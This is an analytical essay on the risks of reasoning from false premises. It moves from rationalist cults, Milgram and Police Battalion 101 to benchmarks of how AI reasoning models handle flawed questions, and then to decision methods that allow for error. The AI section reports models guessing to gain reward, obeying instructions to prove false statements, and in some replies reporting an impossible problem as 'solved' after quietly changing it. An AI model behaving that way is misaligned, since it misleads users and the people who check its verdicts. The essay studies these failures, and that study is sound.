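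Whether anyone killed for that reason is a separate question. Prosecutors allege that Lind was killed to stop him testifying about the earlier attack, which began as a quarrel over unpaid rent. In Pennsylvania, the prosecutor said the daughter was estranged from her parents and that her mother had texted her an apology a few hours before the shooting. People have long killed witnesses and relatives for reasons unrelated to decision theory.

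Some of those involved may also be mentally ill. LaSota's lawyer told a judge in March that she could not follow the proceedings and had accused a judge of belonging to an organised crime ring, according to CP24's *leader of cultlike group linked to 6 deaths to be assessed* (2026). LaSota disagreed with him about how to run her defence, and his doubts are not a diagnosis. But if he was right, it would be a mistake to treat her conduct as an example of consistent reasoning.

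### Isolation

In 2025 Ozy Brennan, a writer in the rationalist community, published *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* in the magazine Asterisk. Brennan counted perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs. Besides the Zizians, these included Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival, and Leverage Research, an organisation that set out to study psychology and where some members came to worry about demons. Most of the groups did not hurt anyone outside them.

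Brennan's explanation is partly about the community's ideas. Its founding essays encourage readers to distrust conventional opinion and act on their own conclusions, and they raise the stakes by warning that AI may destroy the world. Young people arrive hoping that somebody will tell them how to think better and save everyone, which makes them easy to lead. The rest of the explanation would apply to a group with any beliefs. Members of the worst groups lived and worked together and had few friends elsewhere. They also spent a lot of time analysing one another's minds, where mistakes are very hard to detect.

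The effects of the ideas and the isolation can be separated to some extent. Many thousands of people have read the same essays and gone home to ordinary jobs and relatives, and hardly any of them have been violent, so the ideas alone are not enough. Isolation alone isn't enough either, since most communes are peaceful. But isolation changes whom a person conforms to. Someone who sees only six housemates hears from them that a plan is brave, and has no colleagues, parents or old friends around to say that it is mad.

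This makes it hard to say whether the followers were reasoning or conforming. LaSota may have reasoned her way to her views. A follower who came to the same views in a box truck, after months of hearing little else, looks much more like one of Asch's subjects, who gave wrong answers because everyone else in the room did. By the departure claim, that people who reason explicitly stray further from common practice, the whole group would count as reasoners because their behaviour was so unusual. But it was unusual only by outside standards, and a follower would have had to object to stand out within the group.

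### Milgram's experiments

The best-known evidence against going along with others comes from the obedience experiments that Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, began in 1961. A volunteer playing a teacher read out word pairs and had to punish a learner's mistakes with electric shocks, using switches that ran from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. The learner was an actor who received no shocks, but the volunteer could hear him protest and then fall silent. If the volunteer hesitated, the experimenter used prompts such as "The experiment requires that you continue." In the most famous version, 26 of 40 volunteers, or 65 per cent, went on to 450 volts.

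Milgram ran more than twenty versions of his experiment, and the results varied widely. When someone else pressed the switches and the volunteer only had to help with the procedure, 37 of 40 continued to the maximum shock. When two other teachers, secretly actors, refused to go on, only 4 of 40 did. Conformity therefore produced both the worst behaviour and some of the best, depending on what the other people in the room did. Nick Haslam, Steve Loughnan and Gina Perry pooled 21 of the versions in *Meta-Milgram* (2014) and found that 43.6 per cent of 740 participants continued to the maximum.

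Only a little over half of Milgram's volunteers told him afterwards that they had fully believed the shocks were real. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (2020), by Perry and three colleagues, revisited an unpublished analysis by one of his assistants and reported that volunteers who believed the learner was suffering were more likely to stop. Some of those who obeyed had presumably reasoned, correctly, that Yale would not let a visitor electrocute somebody.

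The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher doubt that blind obedience explains the behavior of even those participants in Milgram's experiment who believed the shocks were real. In Jerry Burger's partial replication, nobody continued after hearing the experimenter's final prompt, "You have no other choice, you must go on." This is limited evidence against blind obedience, because participants heard that order only after resisting three milder prompts. Haslam and Reicher argue that volunteers carried on because they identified with the experimenter and thought the research worthwhile. If so, they were acting on a belief in the value of science, and the experiment is not a clear example of conformity without conviction.

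### Police Battalion 101

The men of Reserve Police Battalion 101 knew their victims were not actors. The battalion had just under 500 men from the Hamburg area, many of them middle-aged and working class, whom the German authorities sent to occupied Poland in 1942. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning used post-war interrogations to reconstruct what they did.

On 13 July 1942 their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, told them to round up the Jews of the village of Józefów, send the men of working age to a camp and shoot everyone else. Visibly distressed, he then offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. Ten or twelve stepped forward. The others killed about 1,500 people that day. More men dropped out once the shooting started, by asking for other duties or by hiding, but Browning estimates that no more than 10 to 20 per cent of those ordered to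 shoot avoided it. By the end of 1943 the battalion had shot at least 38,000 Jews and put another 45,000 on trains to the Treblinka extermination camp.

Fear of punishment does not explain this, since Trapp protected the men who declined, and in decades of trials defence lawyers never documented a case of severe punishment for refusing to shoot unarmed civilians. Browning gives a good deal of weight to conformity. The battalion had to do the killing whether or not one man took part, so anyone who stepped out left a horrible job to his comrades and implicitly reproached them. Most of those who refused said they were too weak, which let the others go on thinking of themselves as tough.

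Daniel Goldhagen read much of the same testimony and disagreed. In *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) he argued that the men killed because they believed, as he thought most Germans did, that Jews were a mortal enemy. The testimony can't reliably settle the question, because racial hatred was one of the motives that could turn a killing into murder under West German law. A former policeman under interrogation therefore had good reason to talk about his comrades instead of his convictions. Browning does allow for propaganda and contempt for the victims, but he points out that most of the men had grown up before the Nazis took power and came from a city that had been relatively unenthusiastic about them. Many of the men probably believed some of what they had heard but would never have acted on it alone.

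These men get the highest possible score in the danger formula, p × d × u, if their departure is measured against what Hamburg policemen did before 1933. But other men, who held a false theory about Jews with great consistency, made the policy, and hundreds of thousands of people carried it out for a mixture of reasons. A theorist without followers can kill about as many people as Kaczynski, who killed three, and the followers would have spent the war on ordinary duties such as directing traffic if nobody had given them a murderous idea.

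### Ideals or reasoning

The argument about the Nazis also came up in the comments on *Making your explicit reasoning trustworthy*. It began when a commenter objected that Salamon's examples show devotion to ideals more than reasoning. He added that using rationality for personal gain is much less dangerous. He said that if one of his own odd habits didn't help him, he would stop.

This is a point about feedback. A selfish person sees the results of a mistake in their own life, while someone who acts for God, the working class or future generations may never learn whether those they meant to help gained anything. That is a good reason to worry more about idealists, but feedback protects selfish people less than the objector thought. The overconfident policymaker in the earlier example got a result every round and still went further wrong. Some selfish mistakes also leave no chance to try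 again, as when a person bets their life savings on a business they are 99 per cent sure of, an example Salamon mentions.

Another commenter defended Salamon's side, with the Nazis as the main example. The commenter argued that a great moral failure begins when a group believes it has found an absolute truth. Its members apply a principle that works in one setting to another where it doesn't, and they follow the argument even when their conscience troubles them. The commenter's milder example was the Catholic Church, which extended its respect for procreation into a ban on condoms during the AIDS epidemic.

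A third person replied that base motives were the main cause of the harm in Germany. People enjoyed feeling superior, feared rejection and wanted the victims' property, and the elaborate arguments were more a result of these motives than a cause. The same person conceded that the originators of such doctrines probably did reason explicitly more than most people do, which fits Browning's evidence well.

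Devotion makes a person willing to sacrifice a great deal for an ideal, or to make others do so, and reasoning extends the ideal to cases that its admirers had never considered. Philosophers often accept an appalling conclusion in a seminar but do no harm because they don't act on it. A devoted person who keeps all the customary exceptions to the ideal is usually harmless too. Kaczynski was both devoted and consistent. Writers on these dangers still link to Goetz, as *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* did in February 2026, but "fanaticism" describes most of his and Salamon's violent examples better than "reason" does.

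### The people nobody counts

To know how dangerous it is to act on one's reasoning, we need the rate at which people who do so cause harm, which means also counting those who harmed nobody. This would be true even if Salamon were right about every disputed case, and every terrorist and every Zizian had reasoned from a false premise to a killing.

Engineers are overrepresented among violent extremists, but very few engineers are extremists. In a hypothetical population of 10 million graduates, 12 per cent are engineers, and 1,000 graduates are violent extremists, of whom 44 per cent are engineers. The totals are invented, but the percentages resemble the real ones. In this population, 440 of 1.2 million engineers are extremists, or about one in 2,700, compared with 560 of 8.8 million other graduates, or about one in 16,000. Engineers are nearly six times as likely to be extremists, but anyone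 who avoided engineers for that reason would be wrong about more than 99.9 per cent of them.

Nobody knows even roughly how many people live by their explicit beliefs. Seven Zizians were in jail in early 2026. If 1,000 people had taken similar ideas equally seriously, those seven would be 0.7 per cent of them, and if 100,000 had, they would be 0.007 per cent. Researchers can't settle the number with a survey, because observers tend to apply the label "taking ideas seriously" after something has gone wrong.

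When acting on unconventional beliefs turns out well, people describe it differently. Benjamin Lay, a Quaker who lived in a cave near Philadelphia in the eighteenth century, ate no meat and refused to use anything that slaves had produced. He once took a neighbour's child home for the day without telling the parents, so that they would know how enslaved families felt. In 1738 he ran a sword through a hollowed-out book at a Quaker meeting and spattered slaveholders with red juice from a bladder hidden inside. His fellow Quakers disowned him. Anyone judging him only by his habits in 1740 would have found it hard to tell him from a dangerous crank. Two decades after his protest, Quakers began to discipline members who traded in slaves, and Lay is now a hero of the abolition movement.

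Most cases of people acting on their beliefs are less dramatic, and get less press coverage, than the ones that end up in court. More than 10,000 people have pledged at least a tenth of their income to effective charities through the organisation Giving What We Can, many of them persuaded by a philosophical argument about a drowning child.

Lists of examples, by contrast, miss harm done by conformists. When everyone in a town keeps slaves, no single owner stands out as a case of conformity, so the harm is never listed. Milgram's study of 740 volunteers and Browning's study of a battalion do provide a denominator, but the people in them were all under an authority who asked for something terrible. The studies measure how often people go along in that situation, which most people never face. A fair comparison would have to record how closely each person's conduct matched their stated beliefs,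 then follow a large group for decades, counting people like Lay as well as people like Kaczynski.

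## What do AI reasoning models do with false premises?

Nobody has made that comparison for people, but researchers can give an AI system hundreds of false premises and count every result, including the harmless ones. A language model produces text one small piece at a time and bases each piece on all the text before it. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Each step becomes part of that earlier text, so an early mistake affects later steps just as a false premise would.

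*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, including a linked set. One of the weaker models, GLM 5.3, made a sign error early in the linked set, and the error spread from problem to problem. It solved 21 of the 50 in that run. In another run, without internet access, it solved 26, largely because it did better on the linked set.

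GLM introduced that error itself. An error can also come from the question, if it contains a false statement or leaves out something necessary. A model that rarely makes its own mistakes may still accept other people's, so the two weaknesses need separate tests.

### Do errors pile up?

In 2023 the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued that language models of this kind were "doomed". If a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the answer, its chance of getting all t steps right is p^t. At 99 per cent per step, that is about 37 per cent for 100 steps and less than one in 20,000 for 1,000 steps. By the same arithmetic, ten independent premises that are each 95 per cent likely have a 60 per cent chance of all being true.

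Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, pointed out that the formula also has a hopeful side. The number of steps that a model can complete with a success rate of s is

steps = ln(s) / ln(p)

If s is one half, a model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time can complete a task of 69 steps. At 99.9 per cent it can complete 693 steps, and at 99.99 per cent about 6,930. Each of these improvements in accuracy is less than one percentage point per step, but it lets the model complete a task about ten times as long.

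The formula assumes that a model's accuracy stays the same throughout a task and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that matched common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. Nearly all the models did the first turn almost perfectly. But when they had to answer without written reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, went wrong in more than half of its attempts within 15 turns.

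Accuracy on each separate turn also fell as the task went on, so the old argument was too optimistic on this point. To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with a made-up record containing a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy on the hundredth turn. The more wrong answers the record contained, the more mistakes the models made. Very large models were nearly perfect when the record had no errors, but they still got worse when it had many. A likely reason is that language models learn by predicting how a text continues, and a text full of errors usually continues with more of them.

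When the researchers switched on the reasoning mode of the Qwen3 models, accuracy on the hundredth turn stayed about the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because the written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Deleting the earlier turns also helped models that had no reasoning mode, while telling them to check their own answers helped only partly. So the reasoning models seem to have avoided the effect of their earlier errors by ignoring the earlier answers rather than by finding the mistakes.

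Reasoning also let models add longer lists of numbers in one go. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers. Its reasoning version, R1, managed over 100, and GPT-5 managed 2,176 with at least 80 per cent accuracy. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it made about one mistake in 10,000 steps.

Those models date from 2025. By October 2026, GPT-6 Astra could solve 49 of the 50 physics problems that Chandra and colleagues had collected, for less than $3 each on average. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. One requires finding a relevant paper, adapting its equations from five dimensions to four, writing a program to solve them, and taking care at the points where they are ill-behaved. A mistake in any step is likely to make the final number wrong. Several of Astra's other answers looked wrong at first, until the experts found errors in their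 own solutions.

Chandra and colleagues also say that AI agents have solved important open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, and one bad step is enough to invalidate a proof.

Models can also finish longer tasks than before. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports results from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and a model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes half the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this length doubled every four months in METR's original results. The November 2026 update added much longer tasks and showed that some abilities were still improving exponentially. LeCun's formula still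 holds for a model that has a fixed error rate and never corrects itself. But error rates have fallen a long way, and models can now test their work by running programs, so the formula is no longer a reason to expect failure on a task that takes a person a day.

Some of the remaining mistakes are false assumptions. On the problem that required going from five dimensions to four, GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged. METR's results were also weaker where a computer cannot check the answer. According to Newsroom America, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which presumably involves judging their premises.

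### Questions with something missing

A question can look like an ordinary exercise but be unanswerable because it leaves out a necessary fact, such as the train's speed when asking how long it takes to travel 60 miles. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) reports that reasoning models wrote two to four times as much in reply to such questions as to complete ones, and that the extra text did not help. They often noticed early that something was missing, but then repeatedly went over the question and guessed at what the user meant. Models without reasoning training gave shorter replies and quickly noticed the missing information.

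*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and Chaudhuri, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including some with unknown answers, false premises or outdated information. The right response was often to abstain, or decline to give a definite answer. Training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24 per cent on average, even in mathematics and science, and making models larger hardly helped. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models had some internal representation of whether a problem was solvable, but failed to abstain accordingly.

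Their training probably explains much of this. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many problems and receives a reward for each correct final answer. If every practice problem has an answer, and a wrong answer is penalized no more than a blank, guessing can raise the model's reward but never lower it.

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation directly in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on complete problems and rewarded it only for right answers. Its score on a hard mathematics contest rose from 37 to 65 per cent, but its score on 274 problems with a missing or conflicting premise fell from 22.8 to 8.7. The scale for these problems gives most credit for asking for the missing fact, less for stating the answer in terms of the unknown, and less again for simply declining to answer. The larger Qwen3-14B's score fell further, from 29.2 to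 5.3. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose slightly, from 3.3 to 6.2, but it started so low that it had little room to fall.

Training also repaired the damage. When about 30 per cent of the practice problems lacked a premise, and the rewards favoured asking over guessing, Qwen3-8B scored 51.7 on the incomplete problems, compared with 9.6 when it was merely prompted to express uncertainty. It still got 64 per cent in the mathematics contest. Tong and colleagues used the same categories to reward the model and to grade it, which may partly explain the size of the improvement. In shorter training runs, raising the share of incomplete problems from 30 to 50 per cent lowered the contest score from 61 to 53 per cent.

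### Questions with something false

A question that contains a false statement has nothing obviously missing. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) put each of about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into five questions. The questions ranged in strength from a neutral request for information to a demand for a piece of writing that supported the claim with citations. The researchers gave these questions to six models that were current in December 2025.

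Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, so the decline that Kirichenko and colleagues found does not extend to every kind of bad question. But even with reasoning, the models failed to challenge 26 to 42 per cent of the false claims, and 37 to 70 per cent when the questions were worded most insistently. Insistent wording adds no evidence, so it should not have affected whether a model accepted the claim.

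The researchers also read 240 responses from two of the models, all of which supported a false claim. In 57 per cent of them, the written reasoning expressed doubt. In most of those doubtful cases, the model made small errors while assembling evidence for the user's false premise, and later steps built on these errors until the conclusion was coherent, confident and wrong.

Arena, a website that compares AI models, describes a test by Peter Gostev of 100 nonsense questions written in real professional jargon. The models tested, none newer than GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, clearly objected to between 2 per cent of the questions and 91 per cent, the rate for Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4 objected to 48 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37 per cent. In several families of models, more reasoning lowered the rate. Arena suggests that a model trained to solve whatever it receives will use the extra reasoning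 to build an answer instead of examining the question.

Some newer models do much better. Yang and Wang (2026) wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems for *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*. In each pair, changing a single figure or assumption made one version physically impossible. In one pair, a beam lies on a bed that can push it upwards but cannot hold it down. The loads lift the beam's left end by 3.49 millimetres, but the impossible version includes a gauge reading of 2.84 millimetres downwards at that end. The instructions did not warn that a problem might be flawed, though every reply had to end with "solved" or "cannot solve".

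| Model | Valid problems solved, out of 25 | Impossible problems rejected, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 25 | 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 10 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also rejected all 30 impossible problems. Models that solve more problems are not always better at rejecting impossible ones. Opus 4.8 solved more of the valid problems than GPT-5.5 did but rejected only a quarter as many impossible ones. The ten rejections by gpt-oss-120b don't show that it noticed the false premises, because it also rejected 14 of the 30 valid versions and always cited the difficulty of calculating by hand.

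Sonnet 5 often made the right check but drew the wrong conclusion. It took the gauge reading as confirmation that the beam had stayed on its bed. Three newer models, Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, failed differently. Together they missed 12 of their 90 chances to reject a problem, although all 12 replies stated the flaw. In 11 of those replies, the model corrected the problem, solved the corrected version and reported the original as "solved". This resembles compartmentalisation in people, because the model stated a fact and then gave a verdict that ignored it. An engineer who read the whole reply would see the warning, but a program that read only the verdict would miss it.

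The results were not very stable. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the impossible problems in three runs, but only 12 in another run soon afterwards with the same instructions. Yang and Wang could not tell whether the company had changed the model or whether its results vary that much without any change.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test in mathematics, BrokenArXiv, in which models are asked to prove statements that recent papers show to be false. When the test began in early 2026, models regularly claimed to have proved them. GPT-6 Astra claimed no proofs in its 168 answers to the August edition. It identified the statement as false in 77 answers and said that it could not prove the statement in the other 91.

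Other capable models still have the weakness. On BrokenArXiv's scale, a model that always said it could not find a proof would score 67 per cent. Gemini 4 Argon scored 40 per cent in October, although it answered 83 per cent of that month's ordinary research questions correctly. None of the publicly downloadable models scored above 67 per cent. *PVFH-Bench* (2026) finds that models also tend to reason for longer but less faithfully when asked about an object missing from a picture, and that the extra reasoning can add detail to the false premise.

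### Voting, debate and agreement

People often catch mistakes by comparing answers. A developer can imitate this by asking a model the same question several times and taking the most common answer. This should work well against random slips. If a model gets a calculation right 70 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of 11 attempts will be right about 92 per cent of the time. But Sinha and colleagues found that voting only slightly increased the length of the sums their models could do, perhaps because the errors were not independent.

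Taking a majority vote across several attempts can make a false premise harder to catch. Suppose a model rejects an impossible problem 40 per cent of the time, as Opus 5 did in its worst run. Even if the attempts were independent, a majority of 11 would reject the problem only 25 per cent of the time. A better rule would be to recheck the problem whenever any attempt rejects it, which would flag an impossible problem 99.6 per cent of the time. But if one attempt in a hundred wrongly rejects a valid problem, about 10 per cent of valid problems would also be rechecked.

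Attempts by the same model are unlikely to be independent when the error is in the question, because they share the same text and the same training. If the model always accepts a certain kind of false premise, it will do so in all 11 attempts and the vote will be unanimous, like that of a crowd who all read the same website. The failures in Yang and Wang's test did cluster in this way. Eight of the 12 failures by the three recent models involved the beam on its bed.

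In a debate, several models read one another's answers and can then revise their own. Unlike in a vote, a single model that finds the flaw can explain it to the rest. But Levy observes that groups reason well when their members defend different conclusions, and this should apply to models too. Copies of a model that have all accepted the same premise have no reason to argue about it. In the test that Arena describes, a version of Grok 4.20 that uses several agents clearly objected to 67 per cent of the nonsense questions, compared with 56 per cent for the version with one agent. This is a little evidence that working together helps, but it doesn't show whether the agents argued or just had more chances to notice the nonsense.

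Discussion could do harm if a model with the right answer gave it up to agree with the others, as some of Asch's subjects did. Models do go along with their users. In *BrokenMath* (2025), researchers told Qwen3-4B, a small model, to prove false statements, and it tried to. When they told it to prove the opposite statements, it tried that in 97.7 per cent of cases. A model that follows instructions this readily would be a poor dissenter in a debate unless someone assigned it that role.

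It is also a case in which the false assumption comes from conformity and reasoning then carries the error into the conclusion, as with the people Levy describes who reason well from an unreliable source. A vote or debate cannot be relied on to prevent this if every participant has the same source.

### Checking premises and checking steps

One simple remedy is to give the model an obvious way to object. Yang and Wang retested four models with "flawed" in place of "cannot solve", and asked for the type of defect and a reason. Opus 5 went from rejecting 12 of the 30 impossible problems to rejecting all of them, and Opus 4.8 went from 9 to 30. Sonnet 5, which completed only part of the test, went from none to 15 out of 16. But three of the four models then solved fewer of the valid versions. Sonnet 5.5 gained only three rejections, going from 27 to 30, and lost four correct solutions.

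That drawback is a reason to check the premises separately, before or after the calculation. One of Yang and Wang's suggestions is to add a verifier that can refuse an answer. A separate check could also stop a chain of reasoning when one of its steps fails. *Relay-Bench* (2026) tests models on problems made of several subproblems, and no model stopped because it had failed to solve one of them.

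Developers also need to test any such check on valid problems, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on impossible ones. Without internet access, even GPT-6 Astra rejected two of the solvable physics problems as impossible.

Mathematicians can check the steps of a proof with Lean, a program that is more reliable than a second opinion. It accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the definitions, axioms and earlier results, so a step that only sounds convincing will fail. A person or model must write the proof in Lean's formal language. Dekoninck and colleagues use Lean to grade models' proofs of 53 recent research results. Claude Opus 5.5 proved 47 per cent of them, the highest score, and GPT-6.1 Sol proved 36 per cent.

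Lean cannot check whether a formal statement has the same meaning as the original statement in the paper. Someone experienced in Lean therefore compares each statement with its source before the test, and another program checks that a model has not changed the meaning of the statement it was supposed to prove.

Lean also accepts false assumptions. Suppose an engineer translated the impossible beam problem into Lean, with both the laws of mechanics and the gauge reading as assumptions. Lean would accept a proof that the left end lifts and also a proof that it does not, because anything follows from contradictory assumptions. The engineer could check for this by trying to prove a contradiction from the assumptions alone. A successful proof would show that at least one of them is false. This method could expose the error in the gauge reading, but not the one in the rumour about Comet Ping Pong,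 which was false but consistent with Welch's other premises.

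## How can a decision procedure allow for premises that may be false?

Checking someone's logic won't reveal a false premise that fits everything else they believe. To protect themselves, people have to decide as though one of their premises might be false, without knowing which. Philosophers, economists and bloggers have proposed several ways to do this. Some lower a person's confidence in an argument, and others limit how the person may act on it. Each would sometimes stop people from acting on a correct argument.

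### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the statement that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

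where P(X | A) is the probability of X if A is true. Say the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if it is. The total is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw, so the answer would hardly change if the report had said one in a trillion.

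For most arguments, one in a thousand is probably too low an estimate of the chance of error. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of papers if all of them received the scrutiny that the top journals get, and a paper can be wrong without being retracted. The error may be in the theory, the model or the arithmetic. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because nobody in his day knew about radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, so the yield was 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they expected.

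One example in the paper is a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York, which some people feared might produce "strange matter" that would convert the whole planet. Physicists calculated that the risk was below two in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps, so even a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error at each step gives a 0.3 per cent chance of a mistake somewhere. The argument did contain a mistake. It relied partly on the Earth and other bodies having survived similar natural collisions, but nobody would be left to notice on a planet that had not survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. They corrected for it and still found that the risk was tiny.

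The paper's main test case is the larger collider at CERN, near Geneva, which some people feared might create a black hole. Physicists offered three arguments for its safety, each of which would matter only if the previous ones failed. Ord and colleagues approved, since independent arguments are less likely to all be wrong, but they still wanted more work. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the whole safety case had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They saw no good basis for assuming a figure that low. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of the physicists had spoken of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, which means very little if the argument behind the number could be wrong.

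The method's weakness is that P(X | not A) is a guess. If a safety argument fails, people return to the probability of disaster they would have assigned without it, which can still be low. For a collider, it may be one in a thousand or one in a billion, and the choice between those two changes the result about a thousandfold. The formula can therefore show that a very small estimate is unreliable, but it does not supply a reliable one.

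Ord and colleagues answer two other objections. The first is that even dropping a pencil might conceivably destroy the world. They reply that not dropping it might do so too, so the two risks cancel. The second is that their own argument might be flawed. They reply that even if there is a 90 per cent chance that it is, and that the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the weighted average of the two estimates is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

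Doubt of this kind raises very low probabilities and lowers very high ones. It would have made Welch less sure that children were at Comet Ping Pong, but only if he had allowed for the chance that the rumour's sources had deceived him.

### One chain of reasoning or several

Holden Karnofsky, a founder of GiveWell, gave an example in which discounting for doubt is not enough. Charity A vaccinates children against rotavirus. Charity B does research that might improve the odds of humanity eventually colonising space. A "sequence thinker", who follows a single chain of best guesses, estimates how many lives each charity saves per dollar and then discounts the estimates. Charity A's estimate loses 50 per cent for optimistic evidence and another 50 per cent for doubts about the organisation, which leaves a quarter of it. Charity B's loses 95 per cent because the calculation is speculative, 75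 per cent for doubts about the organisation, 80 per cent because experts prefer A, and 95 per cent because charities like A have a better record, which together leave one 8,000th of the original estimate.

Even after these large deductions, B ranks above A if its first estimate was more than 2,000 times A's. Estimates of the value of settling other planets can easily be that large, because they multiply a small probability by an enormous number of future lives.

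A "cluster thinker" considers the same facts but treats them as separate perspectives. The calculation favours B but gets little weight because it is so uncertain. The quality of the organisation, the experts' views and the track record all favour A, and the cluster thinker is fairly confident in each, so they choose A. They limit the weight of a very uncertain argument, however large the claimed benefit. A shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another gets no more weight than a shaky argument that it is ten times as promising.

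Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimiser's curse, which combines each estimate with prior beliefs, gives a similar result when applied to powers of ten. To take invented numbers, suppose projects like B typically do about as much good per dollar as A, with a standard deviation of one power of ten, and the estimate for B has a standard error of three powers of ten. The estimate then gets a weight of 1² / (1² + 3²) = 0.1. If B looks a million (10⁶) times as good as A, the corrected figure is 10^0.6, or about 4 times. If B looks ten billion times as good, the corrected figure is only 10 times. Under the sequence thinker's percentages, the larger claim would count 10,000 times as much as the smaller one.

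Karnofsky also asks what a drunk person should do about a clever argument for jumping from a height. The person could trust the argument less because they are drunk, but they would have to decide how much less while drunk. An absolute limit on strange actions doesn't depend on impaired judgement in the same way.

Several readers objected in the comments. Robert Wiblin imagined scientists discovering that the universe was 10²² times larger than anyone had thought. A cluster thinker's decision would stay the same because Charity B already had top marks for potential, which seems wrong. He suspected that cluster thinking fails less often, but in the cases where the most is at stake. Nick Beckstead pointed out that a vague fear of causing a nuclear meltdown ought to outweigh several solid reasons that concern only politeness and company policy. He also worried that someone with ten arguments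 for a view can dismiss the loss of one because nine remain. Karnofsky replied that certainty limits an argument's weight but does not determine it, so a moderately certain argument about something very important can still matter a great deal.

Owen Cotton-Barratt objected that the essay's supplement called some medians expected values, although the two differ greatly for quantities this uncertain. In the example above, B's corrected figure of 4 is a median, while the average, or expected value, is about 43 because there is a small chance that B is hundreds of times better than A. A donor who wants to do the most good on average should care about the 43. Karnofsky answered that the averages followed the same pattern as the medians, but agreed that they were much higher. The ceiling is therefore easier to defend for someone who wants to avoid a foolish choice than for someone who wants the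 highest average.

Cotton-Barratt also noted that a slight variation on a perspective can be counted, unnoticed, as an additional vote. If two confident models give very different answers, one of them is badly wrong, and it makes sense to find out which, since the truth probably isn't halfway between them.

Karnofsky thought that the world needed more cluster thinking but had an even greater need for sequence thinking, because a long chain of explicit steps is easier to criticise, leads to deeper understanding, and can reach conclusions that custom would rule out. He had resisted several ideas that he later considered extremely important, because at first they looked like naive chains of logic. He recommended sequence thinking for exploring ideas and cluster thinking for making the final choice. He made an exception for small bets on new ideas when acting on them would help to test them,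 and GiveWell began as such a bet.

### Refusing to be persuaded

A person can also decline to follow an argument at all. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around catastrophes in the solar system. Velikovsky seemed obviously right to him, then the rebuttals did, and then the replies to the rebuttals. This ended when he read other cranks, who were just as convincing and contradicted one another. Alexander concluded that he could not tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history, so he decided to accept what the professors believed and ignore any argument against it, even one he couldn't answer.

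He calls this the correct Bayesian response, and Bayes' rule shows when it is:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance that a true theory's argument convinces) / (chance that a false theory's argument convinces)

Suppose a reader gives a strange theory a 1 per cent chance of being true, then hears a convincing argument for it. If arguments for true theories convince this reader 90 per cent of the time, how much the argument should change the 1 per cent estimate depends on how often arguments for false theories also convince the reader.

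| How often false theories convince the reader | Ratio | Belief after one convincing argument |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 1.0% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 1.5% |
| 30% | 3 | 2.9% |
| 9% | 10 | 9.2% |

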